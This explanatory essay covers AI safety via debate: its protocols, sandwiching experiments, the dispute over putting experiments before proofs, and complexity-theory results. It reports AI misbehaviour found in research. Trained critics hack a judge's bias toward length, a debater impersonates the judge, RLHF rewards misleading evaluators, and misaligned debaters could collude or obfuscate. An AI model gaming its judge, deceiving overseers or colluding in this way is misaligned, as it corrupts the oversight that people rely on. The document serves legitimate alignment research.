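# The case for testing AI debate on real language models before perfecting its theory

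## How AI debate works and what the dispute is about

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves. The search for ways to supervise AI systems on such tasks is known as scalable oversight. In a debate, two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, which may be a person or a weaker AI system, and training rewards whichever system wins. The hope is that true answers are easier to defend than false ones, so that systems trained to win will learn to give true answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

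Developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's outputs, and the training algorithm makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. The raters must be able to tell good outputs from bad ones, which they can often do even for tasks they could not perform themselves. For example, someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it landed one. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, a researcher at New York University (NYU), gave the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A rater who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report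 is correct, and may reward whatever looks correct. Michael said it is well documented that RLHF can reward models for misleading their evaluators.

A second AI system could help by pointing out flaws. But its criticism may also be wrong, and the rater may find it no easier to assess than the original answer, so the criticism needs to be criticised in turn. In a debate, the two systems keep answering each other until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to settle.

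### One debate, step by step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about holidays and two AI systems called Alice and Bob.

1. Both systems receive the question, "Where should I go on vacation?"
2. Each states an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, though the rules would let them agree.
3. They take turns making short statements. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks.
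4. The exchange stops at a fixed limit, or earlier if one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge then names the winner, under an instruction such as to pick whichever system said the most useful true thing.
5. The verdict becomes a reward. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Judges can also report a degree of confidence. In the version that Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described, a judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one.
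6. The training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the debaters' weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour, and moves on to another question. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself. This is self-play, the technique behind the programs that surpassed human players at Go.

The rules that govern all this (who speaks when, who sees what, how the verdict turns into a reward) make up the protocol.

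Under the 2018 rules, a debater who changes position loses. If Alice had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short, though it seems harsh by the standards of human conversation, where people are supposed to learn from each other. The full case for any destination is a tree of points and counterpoints too large to show to anyone. A debate follows only the branch that two strong opponents choose to fight over. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a champion's opening move but can watch two champions play the game out and count the final score.

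The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope that the game will have honest equilibria, in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. They proved a theorem about what perfect debaters could establish before a judge with limited computing power, but they treated whether the central claim holds in any real setting as a question for experiment.

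Later researchers have changed the rules, which affects how to read their results. In the original game the debaters choose their own positions, and Irving and colleagues saw it as a strength that no system has to defend a falsehood. Bowman's protocol assigns each debater one of two answers, so one of them must argue for the wrong answer. When a listener at the talk suggested letting models argue for what they believe, as scientists do in peer review, Bowman replied that nobody can assume a model will pick the side that the evidence best supports. On this view, debate is closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. The debaters can also have different roles. In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind, reported on a protocol in which Alice proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, Bob only criticises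 it, and the judge decides whether Alice was right.

### Debate in training and debate in use

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train an AI system, although many people picture two chatbots arguing while a user waits for an answer. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the system can stop after step 2, giving its answer without a debate. By then, the threat of a capable opponent has already shaped its answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only Alice's first answer when the system is in use, and discard everything Bob and the judge produced. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. In their view, Bob may even lie, provided that the pressure improves Alice's answers.

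Researchers can also prompt already trained models to debate, without changing their weights. These inference-only experiments cost much less than a training run, but they test only whether hearing the arguments helps the judge. Michael described this gap in the evidence in October 2024. Studies had shown that debate could help a supervisor reach more accurate verdicts, but the goal was to train the models themselves to be more accurate.

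The two kinds of result need different measures. *Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge reaches the correct verdict. *Proposal accuracy* is the share of a debater's own proposed answers, such as Alice's opening solutions, that are correct. If Bob's rhetoric persuades the judge to reject a correct solution, judge accuracy falls but proposal accuracy stays the same. Proposal accuracy is the relevant measure for a method that discards the debate before the system goes into use.

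Either number means little without something to compare it with. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge decides without hearing an opponent. For example, a consultant gets the right or the wrong answer to defend on the toss of a coin, and the judge may question it but has nobody else to ask. Michael treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, since there too one system tries to please one evaluator. A simpler baseline is to let the judge answer alone, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call direct question-answering. (LLMs are large language models.)

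Experimenters also have to put the judge at a disadvantage, or they would not be testing oversight. In 2018 language models were too weak to out-think a human judge, so Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters more information than the judge. Their one computer experiment used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, named the digit they would argue for, and then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a lying one chose the six pixels, the honest one prevailed against all nine possible false labels on 88.9% of the images. The debaters were untrained search programs and could not lie about the pixels they revealed, so the result illustrates the game but is weak evidence about arguments in words.

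This design relies on *information asymmetry*, in which the debaters can see something that the judge cannot. In the standard language example, the debaters have read a short story of several thousand words, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Bowman noted that if the debate runs long enough, the debaters will have quoted the entire story, and the judge can ignore their arguments and read it. The alternative is a *capability gap*, where the debaters are more able than the judge but have no extra information, as when a strong model argues about a physics question before a weaker model that sees the same question. A capability gap is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, in which an AI system understands more than its supervisor from the same facts.

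### Sandwiching

It is hard to measure how well people supervise AI systems that know more than they do if nobody can check the answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach to this problem called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is already more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the result. This puts the non-experts in a position that all of humanity may later face, while experts can still catch their mistakes.

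*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a research programme at Anthropic. It uses Cotra's example of a language model that has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of outdated or false material. A group of people with no medical training tries to get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. In an inner loop, the group works on the model until they are satisfied with its advice. In an outer loop, medical experts assess the outcome, and the group tries again with a better method of supervision. The aim is to find methods so dependable that the inner loop succeeds on the first attempt, without correction by experts.

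Their own experiment was a modest first version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model that was often wrong. One group answered questions from MMLU, which are drawn largely from school, university and professional exams. The other worked on QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The experiment used published answers in place of experts.

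| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (five-minute limit) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% (no time limit) |

People working with the assistant outscored both the assistant alone and their own unaided attempts, which is a basic requirement for a sandwiching experiment. However, the results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each of the two groups of five because those two outscored the model unaided and so did not count as non-experts. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which would not happen in real use. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since when a group's combined vote reached the maximum of 99%, it was right on 81% of the MMLU questions and 88% of the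 QuALITY ones.

This experiment did not include a debate, but Bowman and colleagues thought debate especially well suited to the method. A debater on the wrong side of a question is under pressure to make the best case for a falsehood, so even a normally helpful model becomes a realistic adversary for the non-experts. Most later debate experiments have used some form of sandwiching, often with the story-reading task, where a judge who has not read the story plays the non-expert. The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warned in its May 2025 research agenda that tasks people can easily grade may also be unusually easy to supervise, in which case sandwiching would systematically hide the failures that matter most.

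### Proofs, experiments and scarce effort

Both sides of the dispute want proofs and experiments. The 2018 paper follows its theorem with a call for tests on people and machines, and UK AISI calls for theory, data and engineering together in its agenda. They disagree about which should lead, and where a small field should put its limited researchers and computing budget. One camp would train real models to debate now, see how the training goes wrong, and revise the protocol. The other would start with a protocol that provably rewards honesty under stated assumptions, and use experiments mainly to test those assumptions.

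Google DeepMind's oversight team puts most of its effort into empirical work on debate, according to Shah and Farquhar (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, although it has also published a theoretical protocol. Researchers at NYU first tested debate on people and then on models they had trained to win, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Anthropic, which shared Bowman's debate agenda with NYU, contributed the sandwiching study and early experiments with its Claude models as debaters. UK AISI's alignment team starts from what it calls asymptotic guarantees, because it fears that evidence from current models alone may be too weak. These are proofs that a system will meet a specification given enough data, training time and other resources. Members of that team and of the research group Timaeus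 founded Resolution, a nonprofit that pursues both theory and experiment but holds that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Its research directors will report to Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 paper.

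## The argument for putting experiments first

Researchers who want to train real models first have given their reasons piecemeal, in papers, talks and team updates. Put together, the reasons form an argument with five premises:

1. Proofs that debate rewards honesty hold only under stated conditions on the judge and the debaters.
2. The systems that developers actually train do not meet those conditions.
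3. How far they fall short is a fact about particular models and people, and only measurement can supply it.
4. Experiments reveal failures quickly enough for researchers to revise a protocol and try again.
5. Time is short, so methods that are ready sooner count for more.

The conclusion has a weak version, that theorists should let experimental results guide their work, and a strong version, that theory adds little until some protocol works on real models. The premises give the weak version considerable support but do not establish the strong one.

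### What the proofs require

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, restate the 2018 paper's theorem: with optimal debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, the usual standard for a practical computation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it contains problems far beyond what the judge could solve alone. The theorem does not cover debaters who play less than perfectly.

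Both debaters must also be trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge, in which case debate gives no accurate signal even in theory. They propose starting from models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and training them in a way that keeps collusion from starting. Researchers would have to examine a particular model to find out whether it is a safe starting point.

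A full argument that a system is safe needs more than a theorem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) bases its argument on four claims: the system has become good at the debate game, being good at the game implies being mostly honest, the system will not become much less honest during deployment, and the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors. A proof about the rules of debate bears mainly on the second claim. The others depend on how training turned out and on what happens afterwards.

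The proofs come with conditions, but that alone does not show that experiments should come first, because theorists can loosen the conditions and bring the proofs closer to practice. Shah and colleagues describe a later protocol, doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time to prove its case, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. They did not think this was enough, because the honest debater's work still grows with the length of an argument that a human could judge. They wanted it to grow only with the length of an argument that an AI judge could follow, which would presumably be much shorter.

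### Where real debaters and judges fall short

Shah and colleagues write that AI systems "are not optimal, and we should not assume they are". If the debaters that developers train cannot refute a lie, it does not help that an optimal debater could. Shah and colleagues cite obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy problem into hard subproblems that an optimal opponent could answer but a real one could not.

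Judges fall short too. In 2024 the DeepMind team thought its prompted debaters argued quite well, and blamed its disappointing results mostly on models being poor judges. Training then made the judge's weaknesses more serious. In preliminary runs of the August 2026 mathematics experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton let Bob, the critic, write as much as it liked. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Alice's accuracy collapsed. Winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, whatever the merits of the case, is known as judge hacking.

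A further test suggests that the problem lay more with the judge than with Bob's ability to assess Alice's solutions. Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers trained it to do so using the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its verdicts were too noisy for Bob to learn from.

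The proofs could still be useful for real systems, depending on how much it matters that real debaters fall short of optimal play. A program can play Go far better than any human without playing optimally, and a debate between two good but imperfect debaters might still favour the truth most of the time.

### What only measurement can supply

Nobody could have deduced the right length for Bob's critiques. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and found that training was stable at all three. These results come from one judge, a small Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and another judge might need a different limit or a different remedy.

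The timing of the measurement also matters, because a judge may be accurate on ordinary solutions and still fail during training, which rewards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. In the runs without a critic, Alice began to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. If they are right, experiments need to include training runs, because tests on prompted models will tend to overstate the accuracy of a judge that nothing has yet been trained against.

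However, a measurement is more useful when there is a prediction to compare it with. Theory had suggested that a judge who hears a debate should do about as well as one who can read the whole text. That is partly why Shah and colleagues could treat the much poorer results of their 2024 experiments as a problem to explain. The need for measurement is therefore a reason not to rely on theory alone, but theorists can still help by saying which quantities matter and what values to expect.

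### How quickly experiments expose failures

The word limit is the best published example of the cycle that the argument relies on. The researchers saw the critic take over in preliminary runs, changed the rules, and got stable training. They also tried allowing draws and using a critic that did not train alongside Alice, but the results were similar to having no critic or worse. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, without a debate, led to faster hacking than showing it one.

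The successful change may also leave a critic unable to explain a subtle error in 150 words, so the judge could miss flaws that a longer critique would have exposed. Even within the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The judge remained susceptible to such tactics, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton still regard judge hacking as the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

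Over a longer period the cycle looks slower. In August 2024 the DeepMind team planned to train its AI judges to stand in better for human judges, then train the debaters, and then check whether this closed the gaps it had found. Its paper on trained debaters appeared two years later and used an off-the-shelf judge that the researchers never updated. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that the oversight team, one part of DeepMind's wider safety team, had not yet published the empirical work on debate that took up most of its effort. Rory Greig, who co-wrote the August paper, had presented the reward-hacking result in a short talk that March, but little else was public. The cycle may have run much faster inside the company, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the public record.

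The researchers could also see the collapse in accuracy easily, because they had the correct answers and kept them out of training. Nobody has correct answers for open-ended research or questions of judgement, where debate would be most useful. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, held out of training, as a substitute.

The case for learning by trial and error also rests on the assumption that general AI capabilities will not jump suddenly while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this approximate continuity in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. If it holds, researchers can keep testing their methods as models improve and catch mistaken assumptions as they surface. They can plan for the next few steps up in scale and leave arbitrarily capable systems for later. But capabilities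 could still grow quickly over time if the inputs do. The same paper treats it as plausible that AI systems will automate research and set off runaway growth, leaving very little time to notice problems and react. Many rounds of testing might then have to fit into a short period, and the paper proposes giving AI systems more of the safety work in response.

Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's wider safety team, relies on this kind of iteration but doubts that success proves much. In an interview released in June 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Shah said that researchers can study the difficulty of oversight in advance and make headway on it, but that the success of alignment methods on current systems is not much evidence about the problems to come, because today's models are not yet the superhuman systems that would be hard to oversee. On this view, researchers learn more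 from an experiment that fails today than from one that succeeds. Shah was speaking personally, not for Google.

### What urgency favours

Shah and colleagues also state the argument from time most plainly in the 2025 paper. They write that some safety approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, "but it is unclear that they will be ready in time". Others are more ad hoc and empirical, and would be ready sooner "but with rough edges". Because the researchers find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, they want mitigations that developers could put in place quickly at any point, and they focus on those that fit easily into existing training methods.

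They make this point about safety methods in general, and it is not obvious how it applies to debate. Debate needs no new kind of model, and its rewards can go into an ordinary reinforcement learning system. But it takes more training steps than using a judge alone, complicates the software, and makes training harder to keep stable.

Urgency may even be a reason to work on something else. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, expect a growing share of their team's effort to go into putting research into practice, mainly through two other lines of work. One is aligning current Gemini models in ways that should carry over to later systems. The other is AI control, which limits the damage a misaligned model could do, for example by monitoring it. They expect Google's safety to depend on control measures in the near future, but they will keep investing in oversight research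 because alignment is the only approach they know of that might scale to very powerful systems. That reason is long-term, so a researcher moved only by the shortage of time could accept all five premises and still not work on debate.

### Who holds which version

Shah has come closest to stating the weak version. The research organisation FAR.AI hosted a workshop in London in March 2026 and summarised the talks in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). According to this summary, Shah argued that many theoretical proposals are disconnected from how modern systems are trained and deployed. In Shah's view, theory has the most effect when it addresses topics that practitioners care about, makes testable predictions, offers concrete solutions, and accounts for computing costs and the difficulty of implementation. These demands on theorists would make little sense if Shah thought that theory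 could wait.

DeepMind's own record supports the same conclusion. In 2024, when oversight was one of the team's three "big bets", it was still trying to improve on doubly-efficient debate, and Shah and colleagues expected that success would influence which protocols they tested. They meant theory to guide the experiments, which is the reverse of what the weak version recommends. The team has since published another theoretical protocol, prover-estimator debate, which is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. In it, the opposing debater assigns probabilities to the other side's claims instead of having to identify the flawed one.

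By July 2026, the oversight team had recently increased its focus on experiments with debate, according to Shah and Farquhar. This was part of a wider change in DeepMind's safety team, which used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini because it thought they took a lot of effort and were poor analogies for future risks. The safety team now describes itself as "fully in the midgame" and wants its work to end up in Google's products, because it thinks current models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, which could arrive soon.

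The team studies debate empirically, but in the hiring post, Farquhar and Shah list it among the projects they pursue mainly because of conceptual arguments about future AI. They expect that much of the work on current systems will not carry over to the systems that pose serious risks.

The camp that puts theory first also values experiments. Irving and colleagues asked for experiments alongside their theorem, and UK AISI combines theory with evidence from training. At the London workshop, UK AISI researcher Konstantinos Voudouris presented the kind of experimental evidence that the experiments-first camp wants, showing that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. Neither DeepMind's summaries nor Michael's talk contains the strong version of the argument for putting experiments first.

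### Michael's case for investment

Julian Michael's position concerns the money and effort debate requires, not the value of theory. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that models were not very good at judging or debating, so making debate work would probably take many people and a great deal of feedback. Michael expected it to need the kind of investment that companies have already put into their RLHF pipelines before it could produce a competitive result. The work seemed feasible, but best suited to organisations with large budgets for people and computing. More study was also needed on cases where both debaters defend wrong answers, because it is unclear how to choose between them in a way that pushes the model in the right direction.

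If Michael is right, small experiments understate what debate can do, and a disappointing result from one should not count heavily against debate. But supporters could explain away almost any failure this way. Michael conceded that it is "tricky to derisk debate on this front", meaning that a cheap pilot study may not show whether the expensive version would work. An advocate of large-scale experiments would need to say beforehand what result, at what level of spending, would count as failure.

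Michael also doubted that a working debate method would solve alignment as a whole. An overseer can reward a system for following an instruction, but does not know what the person who gave the instruction really wanted, and that person may not know either. Debate would help overseers judge whether answers are correct, but it would not solve this problem.

DeepMind has since put resources into training debaters, but involving far fewer people than Michael had in mind. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider human verdicts hopelessly impractical for many tasks, because an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They expect current AI systems to act as judges in training the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. So their published experiment tests how a particular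 AI judge holds up under training, but not how a human judge would do against the same debaters.

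## Evidence from theory and what the proofs assume

Irving and colleagues proved their 2018 theorem by replacing the human judge with a computer program that reads a question and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. The program must run in polynomial time, while the debaters have unlimited computing power. They showed that every problem in PSPACE (which limits memory but not time) has a judge program of this kind with which optimal debaters always reach the right answer.

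The judge's reach grows with the number of turns. Alone, H can settle only the problems in P, which a program can solve in polynomial time. If one debater, Alice, may offer a statement, H can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once somebody supplies them. If Bob may reply, H can settle whether Alice has a statement that Bob cannot answer. Each extra turn adds a layer, and if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. In symbols, Alice can win the debate about a question q when

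∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means Alice has an opening x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer x₂, and so on until H accepts. The proof takes two lines because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem has this form.

Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They draw the narrower lesson that, in principle, what debate can achieve may depend only on how capable the models are and how well developers can train them, not on how much the judge can work out alone.

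### A liar's sum of 1,024 numbers

Adding up a long list of numbers shows how the game works. Alice claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,300, when the true total is 50,000. The judge has no time to add up the list, but can add two numbers and look up one entry.

When Bob disputes a total, Alice must give totals for the two halves that add up to it. Suppose the halves really come to 26,000 and 24,000. If she reports both correctly, the judge sees that they do not make 50,300. So she has to hide the extra 300 somewhere, perhaps by claiming 26,300 for the first half. Bob points to that half, and Alice must now split its 512 numbers into two groups of 256. After ten rounds, one number is left. Alice claims it is 347, the judge looks it up and finds 47, and Bob wins.

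If Alice's total is correct, she can report every half correctly. Bob never has a false half to choose, and he loses when the last entry matches the list. Alice therefore does best by telling the truth from the start.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one entry. Each further round doubles the length of list a debate can cover, so sixty rounds would be enough for more than a billion billion numbers. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some enormous limit. Bob keeps choosing half of the remaining range, and the judge finally tests whether a single number is prime.

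### When the honest debater makes mistakes

Bob has to choose a false half in every round. If he chooses a true one even once, Alice can win by being honest from then on. If he has a 90% chance of choosing correctly in each round, his chance of getting through all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% per round, it is about 90%.

| Bob's accuracy per round | 10 rounds | 30 rounds | 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
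| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

These figures are illustrative, not experimental. They assume that Bob's errors are independent and that he cannot recover from one, so he could do better in real debates. A truthful Alice who makes no mistakes never loses this game, so a judge could repeat the debate and treat a single loss as proof of a lie. If Bob has a 35% chance of exposing the lie in each debate, he has an 88% chance of exposing it at least once in five independent debates. But repetition helps much less if Bob has the same blind spot every time.

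If Bob cannot tell which half is false and tosses a coin, he reaches the false entry once in 1,024 debates. The judge would do as well by checking one entry at random, so debate helps in this game only to the extent that Bob can find the false half. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call this requirement a serious obstacle for debaters with limited computing power, because finding the flawed part of an argument may be much harder than constructing it. The obfuscated arguments mentioned earlier depend on this difference in difficulty.

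### Four assumptions

Applying the theorem to AI training requires assuming that both debaters play optimally, the judge is reliable on small steps, the question breaks down into such steps, and training reaches the equilibrium.

Without optimal play, a false answer can survive because nobody refutes it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumes an honest debater can simulate an exponential number of steps, which is an extreme demand. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other cannot expose. Self-play helps because both debaters are copies of one model. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead, but admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

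Even if both debaters play perfectly, an unreliable judge can choose the wrong winner. If the judge misreads the last entry in the sum, Alice's false total stands. The program H never errs, but people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or selecting and training better ones. The debate must also reach an end that the judge can recognise. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay, points out that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Experimenters can look for this problem by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion still changes with every reply at the end, the debate is not working.

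Addition is an unusually convenient question to break into steps, because a false total always requires a false claim about at least one half. On other questions, Bob may have no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulation with random noise, where Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. They also doubt whether the method works when a conclusion depends on weighing several kinds of evidence that do not combine by a simple operation.

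Finally, training may never find the honest strategy, or may lose it again. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a copy that has gone back to lying. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the proposed safety case for debate also has to assume that training will come across the good arguments (exploration) and then settle on them (convergence). Training could instead settle on what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the judge does no better than without them. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes a proof that the worst equilibrium of a zero-sum debate is of this kind.

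### Learning from verdicts alone

Most of the theory leaves out training. It assumes the judge's standards are known and covers only whether a winning strategy exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead models debaters who must discover those standards over a long series of questions. After each debate, the debaters learn who won but never the right answer.

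One of their examples has a single question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument settles the matter whatever Bob replies, while with the other the verdict follows his reply. Alice keeps using a combination of answer and argument until it loses. In earlier theory, each debater minimises its losses in the worst case. Bob's worst case is that Alice always uses the unanswerable argument and he loses every time, so any strategy counts as optimal for him, even conceding. In a quarter of runs, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob concedes, she keeps winning and never corrects her answer. If Bob instead minimises only the losses he could have avoided, he contests the weak argument, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average over the whole series.

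This failure comes partly from the definition. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards Bob for actual wins, so he would have a reason to stop conceding. In a further example, which is harder to dismiss, opposed debaters can be wrong on half of all the questions in the worst case even with the corrected goal, while a cooperating pair is wrong at most once. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. But their cooperating pair shares the goal of finding the right answer, and developers cannot assume that a system they do not yet trust has that goal. Irving and colleagues rejected rewards for joint honesty because nobody can specify honesty in advance, so the two systems could agree on consistent lies.

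Lechner and colleagues also proved how much an unreliable judge can increase a learner's mistakes. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner would make with a perfect judge. For every d, there are tasks on which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each prediction, k wrong labels add about k mistakes plus smaller terms. Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate because the debaters never see the correct answers and so cannot tell which of their beliefs a wrong verdict has corrupted. A judge who errs in 1% of debates could therefore leave the trained system wrong far more than 1% of the time, though this is a worst-case result and typical tasks may be less affected.

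### How long a debate has to be

Even with perfect debaters and an error-free judge, a debate can produce the wrong answer if it stops too soon. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simple game in which the world is a long list of features and the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1. The debaters see all the features and take turns revealing them one at a time, and they cannot lie about them. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly. The debate ends once each debater has revealed N features. Each debater is then scored on how close its answer is to the judge's final estimate, compared with its opponent's.

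If the answer depends on N features or fewer, debate produces the correct answer, because either debater can reveal everything relevant without help. With N + 1 relevant features, this guarantee no longer holds. For some questions the worst-case error is 1, the maximum, and for some the average error is ½.

Kovařík and Carey give three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- Some questions are unfair to one side. To prove that every feature on a list is present, the honest debater must reveal all of them, while the liar only has to talk about something else.
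- Others leave the judge undecided until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of features are present, one missing feature can reverse the answer. A judge who thinks each feature equally likely to be present or absent stays at ½ until the last one appears, and the debaters do best by answering ½, which is always wrong.
- A liar can also stall. It reveals an unlikely problem, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the equally unlikely fact that solves it.

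The results are better for narrower classes of question. When the features are independent pieces of evidence, such as survey replies from unconnected people, there is a single optimal answer, and the judge's remaining error depends on the difference between the evidence that each side had no time to present. Kovařík and Carey also considered features that each count half as much as the one before. If the debaters reveal one binary digit of a feature at a time, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary. With L = 1, the error after twenty-five rounds is at most about 3%.

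These debaters can only reveal facts. They cannot make a general claim and challenge each other to find the flaw in it, an ability that Kovařík and Carey think is probably critical to debate's success. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this ability can reduce what the judge has to read. In its game, Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For the odd-or-even question, Alice could give a running tally after each feature. The judge reads the location Bob names, Alice's result at that step, and the two inputs to it. Naming one of s steps takes log₂ s bits, and the result and two inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million features that is about 23 bits, while in the feature-revealing game one debater would have to reveal all million features.

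Their main theorem is more general. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read to decide it correctly. The problems that need only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on n but not on the particular input. The judge cannot read much less. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible runs, so an answer that depends on all n bits of the input requires at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three bits.

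Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure leaves out constants. If checking the original debate took n³ steps, the same formula would give about 63 bits. The judge would still read very little, but the debaters must do the remaining work, and the proof assumes they have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the result holds when debaters have limited computing power or when the judge is an opaque language model, and whether debates between real models show the same pattern. A step in a policy argument is also harder to check in isolation than a step in a computation.

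### What a correct verdict leaves open

All the results so far treat a correct verdict as success. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with the right answer and still use the debate for another purpose. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the debater who correctly argues that it is should win. That debater can choose which true evidence to present, and may pick evidence that also leads the judge to blame poor maintenance, even though nobody asked the judge to decide the cause.

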